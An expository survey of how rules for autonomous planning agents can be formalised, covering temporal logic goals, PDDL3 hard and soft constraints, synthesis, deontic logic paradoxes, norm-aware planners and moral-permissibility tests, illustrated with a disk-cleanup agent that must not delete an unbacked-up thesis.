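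Fahiem Bacchus and Froduald Kabanza introduced goals of this kind to planning in the 1990s, under the name "temporally extended goals". They also used temporal formulas to guide the planner's search. A person who knows that some line of action is a waste of time can write a formula that excludes it, leaving the planner fewer branches to explore. These formulas have the same form as prohibitions, so anyone who later edits the specification should know which formulas are there for speed and which to protect something.

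### Hard constraints and preferences in PDDL3

Gerevini and Long (2006), in *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3*, brought temporal conditions into the standard planning language, with a semantics based on Bacchus and Kabanza's planner. PDDL3 doesn't allow arbitrary temporal formulas. It offers a fixed list of operators, such as `always`, `sometime`, `at-most-once` and `within` (for deadlines), which users can't nest freely. The backup rule becomes

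`(sometime-before (not (thesis)) (thesis-backed-up))`

which means that whenever the thesis is missing, a backup existed in some strictly earlier state. This differs slightly from the LTL version. Suppose the agent has an "archive" action that copies the folder to tape and removes it from the disk in one step. The LTL formula allows it and the PDDL3 constraint doesn't, because there is no earlier state with a backup.

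A valid plan has to satisfy every hard constraint. Gerevini and Long suggest putting some of these constraints in the domain description rather than in individual problems, because they express legal requirements or operating procedures that apply to every plan. Robotics researchers still use the language this way. *SafeGen-LLM* (2026), for example, uses `always` to require that no block ever sits on top of a fragile one. Such constraints can make plans longer. In a maze problem from *LexiCon* (2025), a benchmark for planning under temporal constraints, the shortest plan for reaching a red ball grows from 4 actions to 14 if a green door must stay locked throughout.

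PDDL3 also has preferences, which a plan may violate for a penalty. They are useful when an agent can't satisfy everything its users want. The user gives each preference a weight, and the planner minimises the sum of the weighted violations, possibly together with other quantities such as fuel use. In Gerevini and Long's example, three preferences have weights of 10, 5 and 1. A plan that violates the first and third scores 11, and one that violates the second and third scores 6, so the planner should choose the second plan.

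Now suppose the administrator writes the backup rule as a preference. The cache and logs are locked, so the agent has to delete the thesis to get below 90%. A backup takes 40 minutes and a deletion takes one, and the planner minimizes total minutes plus a penalty of 30 for violating the rule. Backing up first scores 41 and deleting without a backup scores 31, so the planner skips the backup. Raising the penalty to 50 fixes the problem (41 against 51) until somebody installs a slower tape drive that needs an hour, which raises the score for backing up first to 61. The administrator has decided how many minutes of tape time the thesis is worth, probably without realizing it.

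The placement of a quantifier also affects how violations are counted. Gerevini and Long compare two ways of preferring that all tourists visit Paris. If the preference covers the whole statement "every tourist visits Paris", there is at most one violation, however many tourists miss out. If there is a separate preference for each tourist, each one who misses out adds a violation. With thirty theses on a shared disk, the first form penalises the first unprotected deletion but adds no penalty for the other twenty-nine.

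Preferences seem fine for things that can be traded off against each other, such as tidiness and fuel. If no saving of time would justify breaking a rule, that rule should be a hard constraint.

### Conditions to avoid

Many prohibitions don't need the full logic. *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) studies the special case □¬φ, where φ is a condition on individual states that must never hold. The automaton for □¬φ has two states, one for "not yet violated" and one for "violated".

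The backup rule nearly fits this form. Let φ be "the thesis isn't on the disk and there is no backup". As long as backups last, avoiding φ is equivalent to obeying the original rule. But if the agent can reuse the tape, it could back up the thesis, overwrite the tape and then delete the folder. This plan satisfies the original rule, because a backup existed before the deletion, but it loses the thesis. Avoiding φ rules the plan out, so the simpler formula is also the better one here.

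Steinmetz and colleagues compared several ways of enforcing an avoid condition φ. A designer can add ¬φ to the preconditions of every action and to the goal, encode the automaton as extra fluents and actions, or define an auxiliary fact that is true whenever φ is. The planner can also keep the original problem and discard every state in which φ is true.

A planner that discards only the states where φ is true misses those from which the agent can no longer avoid φ. Suppose φ is that the mail server is down, and the agent has to delete the logs. It can only delete them after unlocking them, and can only unlock them while the server is down. No plan can work, but the planner may try moving other files around for a very long time before it runs out of alternatives. Steinmetz and colleagues therefore also compute "traps", sets of states that the agent can't leave without making φ true, and in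 which every goal state satisfies φ. The planner can discard any state in a trap as soon as it reaches it.

They ran these methods on ten kinds of planning problem, with limits of 30 minutes and 4 GB of memory:

| Method | Plans found (573 solvable tasks) | Proofs that no plan exists (290 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Extra preconditions | 43 | 37 |
| Automaton as fluents and actions | 93 | 40 |
| Auxiliary fact | 152 | 65 |
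| Discarding forbidden states | 271 | 83 |
| Discarding, with the best trap method | 279 | 139 |

The first two methods did badly mostly because the planner's preprocessing step rewrites ¬φ in a form that can be exponentially larger than φ. With extra preconditions, the planner repeats this rewriting for every action. Logically equivalent ways of stating a prohibition can evidently require vastly different amounts of computation.

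Traps made a large difference when no plan existed, but little when one did. The best method still proved that a task had no plan in fewer than half of the 290 unsolvable cases. Many of these tasks were designed to make that proof hard, so an ordinary administrator may do better. But someone who adds one prohibition too many should expect the planner to sometimes run out of time without reporting that the rules conflict.

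### An environment that acts back

So far, only the agent has changed anything. In practice, tape drives fail and other people use the disk, so a fixed sequence of actions may not be enough. The agent needs a strategy, which gives its next action for every possible history of what the environment has done. Computing a strategy from a specification is called synthesis.

Researchers treat synthesis as a game between two players. The agent controls one set of variables, Ag, and the environment controls another, Env. A strategy is a function σ: (2^Env)\* → 2^Ag, which maps each finite sequence of environment moves to the agent's next move. For LTLf, σ is a winning strategy if, for every infinite sequence of environment moves, some finite prefix of the resulting trace satisfies the formula. A specification is realizable if a winning strategy exists. The environment may not be hostile or even have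 goals, but the definition treats it as an opponent because the strategy has to work whatever happens.

Suppose that the cache and logs are off limits, so the agent must delete the thesis to get below 90%, and it must still obey the backup rule. In each round the agent picks an action, and then the environment determines whether the tape drive works. Leaving out undeletion, the game has four positions:

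- N: the thesis is on the disk, with no backup.
- B: the thesis is on the disk, with a backup.
- D: the agent has deleted the thesis after backing it up, and has met its goal.
- V: the agent has broken the rule.

Cao and colleagues describe the standard method for finding the positions from which the agent can win, which works backwards from the goal. It starts with Win₀ = {D} and repeatedly adds every position from which the agent has a move that leads into the current set whatever the environment does, stopping when there is nothing left to add. From B, deleting the thesis always leads to D, so Win₁ = {B, D}. From N, a backup leads to B if the drive works and back to N if it doesn't, while deleting leads to V. Neither move is certain to reach B or D, so the computation stops. The game starts at N, which is outside the winning set, so the specification is unrealizable.

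If we add the environment assumption that the drive fails at most twice, position N splits into N₂, N₁ and N₀, according to how many failures remain possible. The backup must succeed from N₀, so N₀ joins the winning set, then N₁, then N₂. The winning strategy is to try the backup until it works and then delete the thesis, which takes at most four actions.

Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues point out in *LTL Synthesis under Multi-Agent Environment Assumptions* that a planning domain is an assumption of this kind, because it limits which effects can follow an action. They also let the agent assume that other agents share its world and that each is pursuing a known specification. For example, a disk agent might rely on a separate backup program that saves changed files every night.

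A winning strategy guarantees success only against environments that meet the assumption. Suppose the formula is "if the drive fails at most twice, then the agent gets the disk below 90% and obeys the backup rule". A third failure makes the "if" part false, so the whole formula is true whatever the agent does next, and a synthesised strategy may delete the thesis without a backup. To prevent this, the designer should move the backup rule outside the conditional, so that the formula becomes "the agent always obeys the backup rule, and if the drive fails at most twice, it also gets the disk below 90%". The agent can guarantee both parts, since it can always leave the thesis alone.

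This doesn't settle how hard the agent should try once the assumption has failed. In an example from *Synthesizing Strategies under Expected and Exceptional Environment Behaviors* (Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues), a robot in a lobby has to reach the roof and has enough battery for 20 time steps. The main lift normally arrives within 5 steps, and a service lift with unpredictable timing is 11 steps away. Waiting at the main lift until the battery runs out guarantees success under normal conditions but can't succeed if the lift is broken. Waiting for 5 to 8 steps and then walking to the service lift keeps that guarantee and gives the robot a chance if the main lift is broken. The paper proves that whenever a winning strategy exists for the expected behaviour, there is one that is also a best-effort strategy for the exceptional behaviour.

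### What "unrealizable" tells the designer

An unrealizable specification isn't necessarily impossible to satisfy. It means that every strategy fails against some behaviour that the assumptions allow. In these games one side or the other always has a winning strategy, so an unrealizable specification comes with a strategy for the environment. In the disk example this is simply "keep the drive broken". That is useful to a designer, who can look at it and decide whether it could really happen. If it couldn't, an assumption is missing. If it could, the specification promises too much, and the designer has to weaken it or buy a second tape drive. (Assumptions bring a danger of their own, because an agent can sometimes win by making one false.)

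A designer can also settle for less than a guarantee. Aminof and colleagues call a strategy best-effort if no other strategy dominates it. One strategy dominates another if it succeeds against every environment behaviour that the other does, and at least one more. In the disk game with no assumption about the drive, waiting forever isn't best-effort, because retrying the backup sometimes succeeds and waiting never does. Best-effort strategies always exist, and if the specification is realizable, every best-effort strategy is a winning one. In the worst case, finding one is no harder than ordinary synthesis.

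An agent with several objectives can try to achieve as many as possible. Cao and colleagues give the example of a robot that wants to visit five rooms and must choose between two paths. The first always leads to room 1. The second leads either to rooms 2 and 3 or to rooms 4 and 5, and the environment determines which. The robot should take the second path if the number of rooms it visits is what counts, because that path always leads to two. But the second path guarantees no particular room, so the robot should take the first if only the rooms it can guarantee in advance count.

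These methods let the agent give up any objective on the list if it gains enough on the others, which is also the problem with weighted preferences. The designer should therefore make any prohibition that matters a separate requirement and let the agent optimise over the rest.

### How hard these problems are

Deciding whether a STRIPS problem has a plan is PSPACE-complete. Roughly, this means a program can solve it with a modest amount of memory, but every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. A disk with 100 files that the agent can delete independently has 2¹⁰⁰ reachable states, too many for a planner to visit. Replacing the final-state goal with an LTLf formula doesn't change the complexity class, as long as only the agent acts.

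LTLf synthesis and LTL synthesis are both 2EXPTIME-complete. The running time can grow as 2 to the power of 2ⁿ, where n is roughly the length of the formula. For n = 10, that is about 10³⁰⁸. One exponential comes from turning the formula into an automaton that can be in several states at once, and the other from making that automaton deterministic. "Complete" means this is also a lower bound, so no future algorithm will be fast on every formula.

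But according to Aminof and colleagues' paper on best-effort synthesis, the step that makes the automaton deterministic is exponential at worst and often polynomial in practice. The backup rule needs three states. Backup rules for ten theses need 1,025, one for each combination of *waiting* and *released* plus one for *violated*. A computer can handle that easily, but thirty theses would need about a billion states if a program listed each one separately. Solvers avoid this by storing large sets of states in decision diagrams, which save space by sharing the parts that many states have in common.

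Modern solvers also don't always build the whole automaton. *Engineering an LTLf Synthesis Tool* (Duret-Lutz and Zhu, 2026) describes a solver that treats the automaton as a game and solves it during construction, so it can stop as soon as the winner is determined. Duret-Lutz and Zhu report that it beats existing tools on their own benchmarks. Cao and colleagues built multi-objective problems from the benchmarks of an annual synthesis competition, and report that their methods solved a large fraction of them within the time limit. This is encouraging, but competition problems are selected by the people who submit them, and may not closely resemble what an administrator would write.

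Infinite traces are harder to handle in practice because their automata need more complicated acceptance conditions. Much recent work tries to use finite-trace methods instead. *Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques* (2026) translates LTL into combinations of finite-trace formulas, so that a solver can shrink each intermediate automaton before combining them. *Fast Obligation Translation and Synthesis* (2026) speeds up synthesis for obligations, which are simpler than full LTL and consist of logical combinations of "always" and "eventually" requirements. Its benchmark contains 108 such specifications from competitions, 48 of which are pure safety properties.

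Another approach is to have a language model guess the solution. Schmitt and colleagues (2026) give temporal specifications to large reasoning models, use a formal verifier to check the circuits they produce, and return any errors to the model for another attempt. A circuit that passes is provably correct, however the model arrived at it. But if the model keeps failing, the designer still doesn't know whether the specification is unrealizable or just difficult.

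## Permissions, obligations and rules that can be broken

A planner that treats the backup rule as a constraint discards every plan that would delete the thesis too early. The agent may still delete it too early if it mistakes last year's backup for a current one, or runs a command that does more than its description states. Most offices would then expect the agent to tell the owner and try to restore the file, but the constraint does not require either.

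A norm can include that instruction, because it classifies behaviour as legal or illegal instead of ruling it out. According to *Thou Shalt is not You Will* (Governatori, 2014), a norm can also name a compensation. If the agent breaks the norm and then compensates, its behaviour still counts as legal, though less good than if it had complied.

*Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* (Shams, De Vos and colleagues, 2017) describes two ways to build norms into an agent. Under regimentation, the agent must comply, which turns the norms back into constraints. Under enforcement, the agent can choose whether to comply, but is punished for violations or rewarded for compliance.

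### Obligatory, permitted, forbidden

Deontic logic is the logic of obligation and permission. Its standard version adds one operator, O, to ordinary logic, and Op means "it is obligatory that p". In this notation, p is forbidden if O¬p and permitted if ¬O¬p.

To give O a meaning, the logic picks out a set of ideal worlds, in which everything is as it ought to be. Op is true if p holds in all of them, and p is permitted if it holds in at least one. There is always at least one ideal world. Three principles follow:

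- **K:** O(p → q) → (Op → Oq).
- **D:** Op → ¬O¬p. Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.
- **N:** If p is a logical truth, then Op.

In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm found four sentences that this logic can't handle. A man ought to go and help his neighbours. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming. He doesn't go. Common sense finds these sentences consistent, and none of them seems to follow from the others. With g for "he goes" and t for "he tells them", the standard logic derives a contradiction:

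1. Og (first sentence)
2. O(g → t) (second sentence)
3. ¬g → O¬t (third sentence)
4. ¬g (fourth sentence)
5. Og → Ot (from 2, by K)
6. Ot (from 1 and 5)
7. ¬O¬t (from 6, by D)
8. O¬t (from 3 and 4)
9. Contradiction (7 and 8)

Line 3 is a contrary-to-duty obligation, one that applies once another has been violated. Line 2 puts the O outside its conditional, while line 3 puts it inside. Writing both the same way removes the contradiction but makes one of the rules redundant. If line 2 becomes g → Ot, it follows from line 4 alone, because a conditional with a false "if" part is true. If line 3 becomes O(¬g → ¬t), it follows from line 1, which also implies O(¬g → p) for any statement p.

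### The same paradox on the disk

Let d mean that the agent deletes the thesis without a backup, and r that it restores the thesis afterwards. The administrator has two rules, and the agent has broken the first:

1. O¬d
2. d → Or
3. d

This looks harmless, since nothing here corresponds to Chisholm's second sentence. But the agent can restore only what it has deleted, so r → d is true in every possible world, including the ideal ones. That gives the rest of the derivation:

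4. O(r → d)
5. Or (from 2 and 3)
6. Od (from 4 and 5, by K)
7. ¬O¬d (from 6, by D), which contradicts line 1

A duty to tell the owner that the thesis is gone leads to the same result if the message must be true. In ordinary logic everything follows from a contradiction, so a program that reasoned this way could conclude that the agent is obliged to wipe the disk.

Adding time to the logic helps with the duty to restore the file. After the deletion, every future still open includes it, so the ideal worlds are the best of those futures, and in these the agent restores the file. But adding time doesn't help with "if you are going to delete the thesis without a backup, warn the owner first", or with Chisholm's own example, because in both cases the second duty falls due while the agent can still comply with the main rule.

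Many logicians therefore use a two-place obligation, O(q | p), meaning that q ought to hold given p. They rank worlds from better to worse and check whether q holds in the best worlds where p does. The best worlds overall contain no deletion, and the best worlds with a deletion also contain a restoration, so both rules can be true together. However, O(r | d) and d no longer automatically imply O(r), and logicians disagree about when that inference is allowed.

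### A privacy law in temporal logic

Since good tools exist for checking traces against LTL formulas, many researchers have written norms in LTL instead. Governatori argues that this can misrepresent them. His example is a fictional Privacy Act, modelled on Australian law:

- Section 1 forbids collecting personal information without a court order.
- Section 2 excuses an illegal collection if the collector destroys the information before accessing it.
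- Section 3 forbids collecting medical information, unless the collector is permitted to collect personal information.

A firm with no court order collects personal and medical information, then destroys the personal information unread. Destroying the personal information excuses the breach of collecting it, but doesn't mean the firm had permission to collect it, so collecting the medical information was illegal. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including judges and law professors, and all of them agreed.

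In his LTL translation, a prohibition on p becomes □¬p. If a permission is just the absence of a prohibition, "p is permitted" becomes ¬□¬p, which is equivalent to ◇p, "p happens at some point". Section 2 is harder to translate. "If collecting is forbidden and the firm collects" becomes □¬personal ∧ personal, which can never be true. Governatori therefore introduces a compensation operator. The formula φ ⊗ ψ is true if φ always holds, or if φ fails at some step and ψ holds at that step or later. The Act becomes:

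- ¬order → (¬personal ⊗ destroyed)
- order → ◇personal
- □¬personal → □¬medical
- ◇personal → ◇medical

The firm satisfies all four formulas. It satisfies the first because the destruction compensates for the collection. The second doesn't apply because there is no court order, and the third doesn't apply at the start because the firm did collect personal information. The fourth is true because both collections happened. In effect, the firm's illegal collection of personal information counts as permission to collect it, and this permission then lifts the ban on collecting medical data. The compensation operator doesn't prevent this, because the mistake is in how "permitted" was translated. A firm that has a court order and collects nothing also violates the second formula, although it should not.

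Governatori concedes that he has refuted one formalisation and not LTL as such. Another one gets the case right:

□((personal ∧ ¬order) → ◇destroyed) ∧ □(medical → order)

The firm violates the second part, but to write that part, someone first had to work out that section 3 amounts to requiring a court order. Governatori objects to such fixes because people do the legal reasoning and the program only checks the result. This seems a minor problem for an administrator with three rules, but it is serious for a statute that changes. If parliament adds a second ground for collecting personal information, someone has to find and rewrite every formula that assumed there was only one.

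The paradox also arises in standard deontic logic. Governatori conjectures that it affects any logic in which "permitted" means "true in at least one state that is more or less legal", because a compensated breach leads to such a state.

### Recording the breach

Another approach, which goes back to the logician Alan Ross Anderson, is to treat a violation as a fact about the world. An action is forbidden if it leads to a state with a violation marker. The disk rules become:

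- If the agent deletes the thesis without a backup, V₁ is true.
- If it does so and doesn't restore the thesis within an hour, V₂ is true.

An agent that deletes the file and then restores it has V₁ on its record, and one that deletes it and does nothing more has V₁ and V₂. No contradiction arises, because the rules allow V₁ to be true. If every breach were marked with the same V, the two agents would have the same record, and an agent would gain nothing by restoring the file.

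One label per norm still can't distinguish repeated violations of a recurring duty. Mellema and Dignum (2022), in *Linking sanctions to norms in practice*, point out that an earlier temporal version of this idea couldn't represent an obligation such as paying rent. Their markers record the norm, the agent, when the behaviour began to count as a violation and when the violation occurred, so a backup missed on Monday is distinct from one missed on Tuesday. The markers can also link norms. In their example, one norm forbids littering in a plaza, and violating it activates a second norm, which requires the litterer to pick up the rubbish by a deadline and imposes a fine if they don't. Picking up the rubbish repairs the violation of the first norm.

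Markers can also avoid the mistake in the privacy case. Collecting personal information without an order produces a marker, and destroying the information adds a repair but does not erase the marker. Section 3 can then depend on whether collecting personal information would produce a marker, not on whether somebody collected it.

### What silence permits

Rule books leave most actions unmentioned. Shams and colleagues assume a "permissive society", in which everything is permitted unless explicitly prohibited and the agent knows every action available to it. Under this default, an administrator who bans only deletions also permits the agent to move the thesis to a stranger's file-sharing site.

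The default determines what the agent may do, but not whether anyone meant to allow it. The administrator may have approved uploads or may never have thought of them, and the difference matters when the rules change. If the administrator later bans all transfers of student work, a deliberate permission to send theses to their examiners should probably survive as an exception, but a permission that existed only because no rule forbade sending them should not. Governatori's court order is a deliberate permission that overrides a prohibition.

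In a "prohibitive society" the agent may do only what somebody has explicitly permitted. This rules out the upload, but it also rules out undeleting a folder until someone lists that action, so an agent could have a duty to restore the thesis and no permission to do it. The choice between the defaults depends on whether a forgotten prohibition or a forgotten permission is worse. The more actions an agent has, the more likely a list of prohibitions is to miss a harmful one, so the prohibitive default seems to suit a general-purpose agent with access to other people's files.

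### A planner that weighs norms against goals

The planner that Shams and colleagues built extends STRIPS with actions that take time, several goals at once, and norms. Each goal has a value. A norm is a tuple ⟨d_o, a_con, a_sub, dl, c⟩:

- d_o is o for an obligation or f for a prohibition.
- a_con is the action that activates the norm.
- a_sub is the action that the norm requires or forbids.
- dl is the deadline, counted from the end of a_con.
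- c is the cost of violating the norm.

Their example is an agent that plans relief work after an earthquake. It has two norms:

- ⟨f, detectShock, buildShelter, 3, 5⟩: don't start a shelter within 3 time units of detecting a shock, at a cost of 5.
- ⟨o, detectPoison, stopWater, 2, 10⟩: stop distributing water within 2 time units of detecting poison in it, at a cost of 10.

If the agent starts detecting a shock at time 3 and detection takes one time unit, the ban takes effect at time 4 and ends at time 7. Starting a shelter at time 4, 5 or 6 violates the ban. Each further detection creates a new instance of the norm, with its own deadline and penalty.

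Any workable sequence of actions that satisfies at least one goal counts as a plan, even if it violates norms. The planner then looks for the plan with the highest utility:

Utility(π) = (sum of the values of the goals π satisfies) − (sum of the costs of the norms π violates)

The agent uses this formula to resolve conflicts between goals and norms. Running a hospital is worth 25 and requires medics, medicines and a water supply, all at the same time. Suppose the agent detects poison between times 0 and 1, then starts a three-unit trip to get medicines. To comply with the water norm, it must turn off the supply before the medicines arrive, so it can't run the hospital. Violating the norm carries a penalty of 10 but still yields 25 − 10 = 15, so the agent keeps the poisoned water running. It resolves conflicts between norms the same way. If an auditor obliges the agent to keep the old logs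 and a privacy officer obliges it to delete them, it breaks whichever rule carries the smaller penalty.

Sometimes a different order of actions removes the conflict. If the agent starts the trip at time 0 and detects the poison between times 1 and 2, the medicines arrive at time 3, while the water is still on. The hospital then has everything it needs for one time unit, and the agent can still turn off the water within the deadline. It scores the full 25 because a goal counts as satisfied if its conditions hold in at least one state. In the same way, a disk agent could delete the thesis to bring the disk down to 88%, then restore the thesis, and still get full credit for the below-90 goal with the disk back at 94%.

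Shams and colleagues give three plans for the earthquake. One runs only the hospital and scores 25. The other two also set up a survivors' camp, worth 18, but one of them violates the shelter norm twice and scores 33, while the other violates nothing and scores 43. (By their formal description no plan can build the camp, because evacuating the area requires a detected shock, building a shelter requires that there be none, and no action cancels a detection. Their program leaves out the second requirement.)

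Detecting a shock takes 1 time unit, evacuating 5, securing the area 3 and building the shelter 4. Together these fill all 13 units that the program allows, so construction has to start at time 9, long after the first ban has ended. The two violations must therefore come from two more detections just before construction, at times 7 and 8. The plan that scores 43 has the advantage of leaving these out, so it doesn't detect any aftershocks.

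That is a flaw in how the norms are activated. Detecting poison is one of the agent's own actions, so the agent can keep a norm from applying by not testing the water. Testing can't raise its score either, since finding poison only creates a duty. Shams and colleagues mention norms that depend on states as future work, such as a duty to open a dam while the river is above a certain level. A duty to stop the water whenever it contains poison would close this loophole, as long as the world model represents undetected poison.

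### Rules with exceptions

Weights are a poor way to express exceptions. If the owner of a file agrees to its deletion, the agent shouldn't pay a reduced penalty for deleting it, because there is no violation. Gelfond and Lobo (2008), in *Authorization and Obligation Policies in Dynamic Systems*, designed a language for rules of this kind, called AOPL. An authorization states whether an action is permitted, and an obligation states whether the agent must perform an action or refrain from it. Either can be strict or a default, which the writer marks with the word "normally", and one default can take priority over another:

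- d1: normally ¬permitted(delete(F)) if no_backup(F)
- d2: normally permitted(delete(F)) if owner_agrees(F)
- prefer(d2, d1)

A translator turns the policy into an answer set program, a list of logical rules from which a solver computes answer sets, the consistent sets of conclusions that the rules support. The first default becomes

¬permitted(delete(F)) ← no_backup(F), not ab(d1), not permitted(delete(F))

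Here "not" means that the program can't prove something. So the program forbids deleting an unsaved file unless it can prove that d1 has an exception, ab(d1), or that the deletion is permitted. The preference adds the rule ab(d1) ← owner_agrees(F), so the prohibition doesn't apply if the owner agrees.

Policies in ordinary English rarely state which of their rules are defaults. *An ASP Framework for the Refinement of Authorization and Obligation Policies* (Inclezan, 2023) discusses an example in which officers may not command a mission they authorised, but colonels may. If both rules are strict, the policy becomes inconsistent as soon as a colonel authorises a mission. If both are defaults, the program has two answer sets, one that permits the colonel to take command and one that forbids it, unless the policy states which rule has priority.

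Inclezan adds a rule that officers must command a mission if a superior orders them to. A captain who authorised a mission and then receives such an order must do something forbidden. Standard deontic logic would treat this as a contradiction, but AOPL doesn't connect obligations with permissions, so it allows both conclusions. Inclezan's program detects such conflicts and shows the author which sentences of the original policy cause them. This is probably the right response when nobody intended the conflict, since a program has no good basis for guessing which rule the author cares about more.

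AOPL also distinguishes between actions that a policy explicitly permits, actions that it explicitly prohibits, and "underspecified" actions, which it neither permits nor prohibits explicitly. The policy's writer therefore doesn't have to choose a default for underspecified actions, and a designer can decide separately how cautious the agent should be about them. *APIA* (2021) uses these compliance grades in an architecture for agents that act on intentions.

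### Agents that break rules knowingly

A "strict" rule in AOPL has no exceptions, but an agent may still be able to break it. *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (Tummala and Inclezan, 2025) describes agents that do so deliberately. It extends the language with statements such as penalty(r, 3), which adds a 3-point penalty for each time step at which the agent violates rule r. Unlike a weighted formula, the program also lists the rules a plan breaks and the penalty for each breach. A later paper, *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026), keeps the basic design of penalising plans that violate a policy instead of ruling them out.

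The main test uses a self-driving car on a map with fourteen locations. In normal mode, the car minimises penalties first and travel time second. In emergency mode, it minimises time first, so penalties only decide between equally fast plans. In one example, the normal plan takes 67 time units and breaks no rules, while the emergency plan takes 30 and collects 15 penalty points, mostly for speeding.

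Tummala and Inclezan didn't want the car to run people over in an emergency, so they gave the rules about pedestrians and school buses a penalty of 50 and added a hard constraint against any plan that incurs it. An earlier planner, by Harders and Inclezan, had a "risky" mode that ignored policies and looked for the shortest plan, and in one scenario it drives through a crossing while people are on it. The new planner stops for them, but it reaches the crossing at 85 mph on a road with a 25 mph limit. The constraint allows this because speeding is an ordinary violation, and it protects people only in the situations that Tummala and Inclezan listed.

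The finer distinctions also take longer to compute. With eleven possible speeds, the new planner took between 12 and 19 seconds per problem, compared with about one second for the old one. In a simpler test with locked doors and rooms on fire, the new planner was faster.

### Should any rule be unbreakable?

The main argument for hard constraints is that the agent's numbers or beliefs may be wrong, and a hard constraint applies regardless of what a goal is worth or how urgent the agent believes it to be. Without one, raising a goal's value for an unrelated reason can unintentionally make a norm worth breaking, just as the slower tape drive made the backup rule worth breaking. In Tummala and Inclezan's system, the single fact "emergency" makes any saving of time outrank any number of ordinary penalties, so a false report of an emergency would be enough to suspend the traffic rules.

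However, nobody who writes rules can foresee every case, and several reasonable prohibitions can together leave the agent with no plan. Doing nothing isn't always safe, as with the office rule that left the mail server to fail. Tummala and Inclezan raise the trolley problem, in which every option harms someone. Their hard constraint would reject all the options, so they let the people in charge replace it with an instruction to minimise the harm. Which harms could justify which breaches is a question for moral theory. Mellema and Dignum describe a planner that compromises by allowing violations only in plans that also repair them. This seems reasonable for a duty to keep the disk below 90% full, but not for a ban on deleting an unsaved thesis, which the agent may be unable to restore.

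The argument for norms that I think is hardest to answer doesn't depend on letting the agent break rules by choice.

An agent can break even a hard constraint by accident, because the constraint only limits which plans the agent is willing to choose. Suppose a rule forbids an agent to delete its owner's thesis unless a backup exists. If the agent's world model is wrong, the thesis can still be lost, even though the agent predicted that every plan it considered would keep it. The rule therefore also needs a contrary-to-duty obligation, which applies once the rule has been broken. If the thesis is gone and there is no backup, the agent must stop writing to the disk, tell the owner and try to restore the file.

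## Moral principles as tests on plans

A norm covers only the conduct its author thought to regulate. Moral philosophers have looked for principles that apply more widely, such as "never use harm to somebody as a means", and a program can apply some of these as tests. A planner finds a plan that reaches the goal, and a second program then checks whether it is morally permissible.

In *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (2019), Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel developed such tests for classical planning. Researchers in machine ethics, the field that tries to build moral reasoning into machines, had traditionally judged one action at a time. That works badly for plans, since a utilitarian agent that judged each step separately could never accept a small loss now for a larger gain later. Both the 2019 paper and its journal version, *Evaluation of the Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (2020),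 address how to judge a whole plan and how much computation this takes.

### Six definitions

Lindner and colleagues extend the STRIPS model in two ways. Events can happen at fixed times without the agent doing anything, and a utility function u gives a number to every action and every fact. Negative numbers mean morally bad, zero means neutral and positive numbers mean good. The utility of a state is the sum of the utilities of the facts that hold in it. A plan with actions a₀, …, aₙ₋₁ and final state sₙ is permissible under each principle on these conditions:

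- **Deontological:** u(aᵢ) ≥ 0 for every action in the plan.
- **Utilitarian:** u(sₙ) ≥ u(s′) for every reachable state s′.
- **Do-no-harm:** every bad fact in sₙ would still hold at the end, whichever of its actions the agent left out.
- **Asimovian:** every bad fact in sₙ would hold at the end of any alternative plan too. (Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics also forbids a robot to allow harm through inaction.)
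- **Do-no-instrumental-harm:** no bad fact in sₙ is a means to a goal.
- **Double effect:** the plan passes the deontological test, at least one goal fact is good, no goal fact is bad, no bad fact is a means to a goal, and u(sₙ) > 0.

The do-no-harm test has to check what happens when each possible subset of the plan's actions is left out, because leaving out only the whole plan can hide a harm. Suppose a harm exists at the start, the first action cures it and the second brings it back. The harm is present at the end with or without the plan, so the plan seems to have made no difference. But if the agent had left out only the second action, the harm would have stayed cured.

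### The footbridge

Lindner and colleagues try the definitions on two dilemmas. In both, a runaway tram is about to kill five people. In the classical trolley problem, a bystander can pull a lever that diverts the tram onto a side track, where it kills one man. In the footbridge version, the only way to save the five is to push a big man off a bridge so that his body stops the tram. Many people accept pulling the lever but not pushing the man.

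The survival of the five is worth 5 and their death −5. The one man's survival is worth 1 and his death −1. Pulling the lever has value 0 and pushing the man has value −1. In both dilemmas, acting therefore leads to a state worth 5 − 1 = 4, and doing nothing leads to a state worth 1 − 5 = −4.

| Principle | Push the man | Pull the lever | Do nothing (either case) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | no | yes | yes |
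| Utilitarian | yes | yes | no |
| Do-no-harm | no | no | yes |
| Asimovian | no | no | no |
| Do-no-instrumental-harm | no | yes | yes |
| Double effect | no | yes | no |

Pushing fails the deontological test because the act itself has a negative value, and it fails the do-no-harm test because the man would live if the agent did not push him. The utilitarian test requires pushing, since 4 is the best total available. The Asimovian principle permits no option in either dilemma, since each option involves a death that the other avoids. Double effect permits pulling the lever but leaves the agent with no permissible option on the footbridge, because doing nothing gives a total below zero. A designer who adopts either of the last two principles has to decide what the agent does when every option fails.

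The deontological, do-no-instrumental-harm and double-effect principles all permit pulling the lever and forbid the push, as many people do. This agreement is some evidence for the principles, but a utilitarian would answer that the common intuition is wrong. Computation can't settle that dispute, so whoever deploys the agent has to choose a principle.

### Telling a means from a side effect

The program tests whether a fact is a means to the goal by deleting it from the effects of some of the agent's actions. The agent still performs every action. If any such deletion makes a goal fact false at the end, the deleted fact was a means to that goal fact.

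In the lever case, if the man on the side track doesn't die, the tram is still diverted and the five still live, so his death is a side effect. In the footbridge case, the push has a single effect, "the man is dead on the track". Without that effect, he is still on the bridge, the tram runs on and the five die, so the program counts his death as a means.

The program has to try deleting the fact from different combinations of actions. If an agent switches on a lamp and lights a candle, the room stays bright unless the program deletes both effects. If the agent presses a toggle switch twice, deleting the effects of both presses doesn't change whether the light ends up on, but deleting the effect of only one does.

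The footbridge verdict depends on treating "dead on the track" as one fact. A modeller could instead split it in two, so that the push puts the man on the track and the tram then kills him. In that version, his body stops the tram whether or not he survives, so his death is no longer a means, and do-no-instrumental-harm permits the push. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. Double effect still forbids the push, but only because someone assigned pushing a value of −1. The modeller can restore the old verdict by giving "the man is on the track" a negative value, but must already know which verdict is right.

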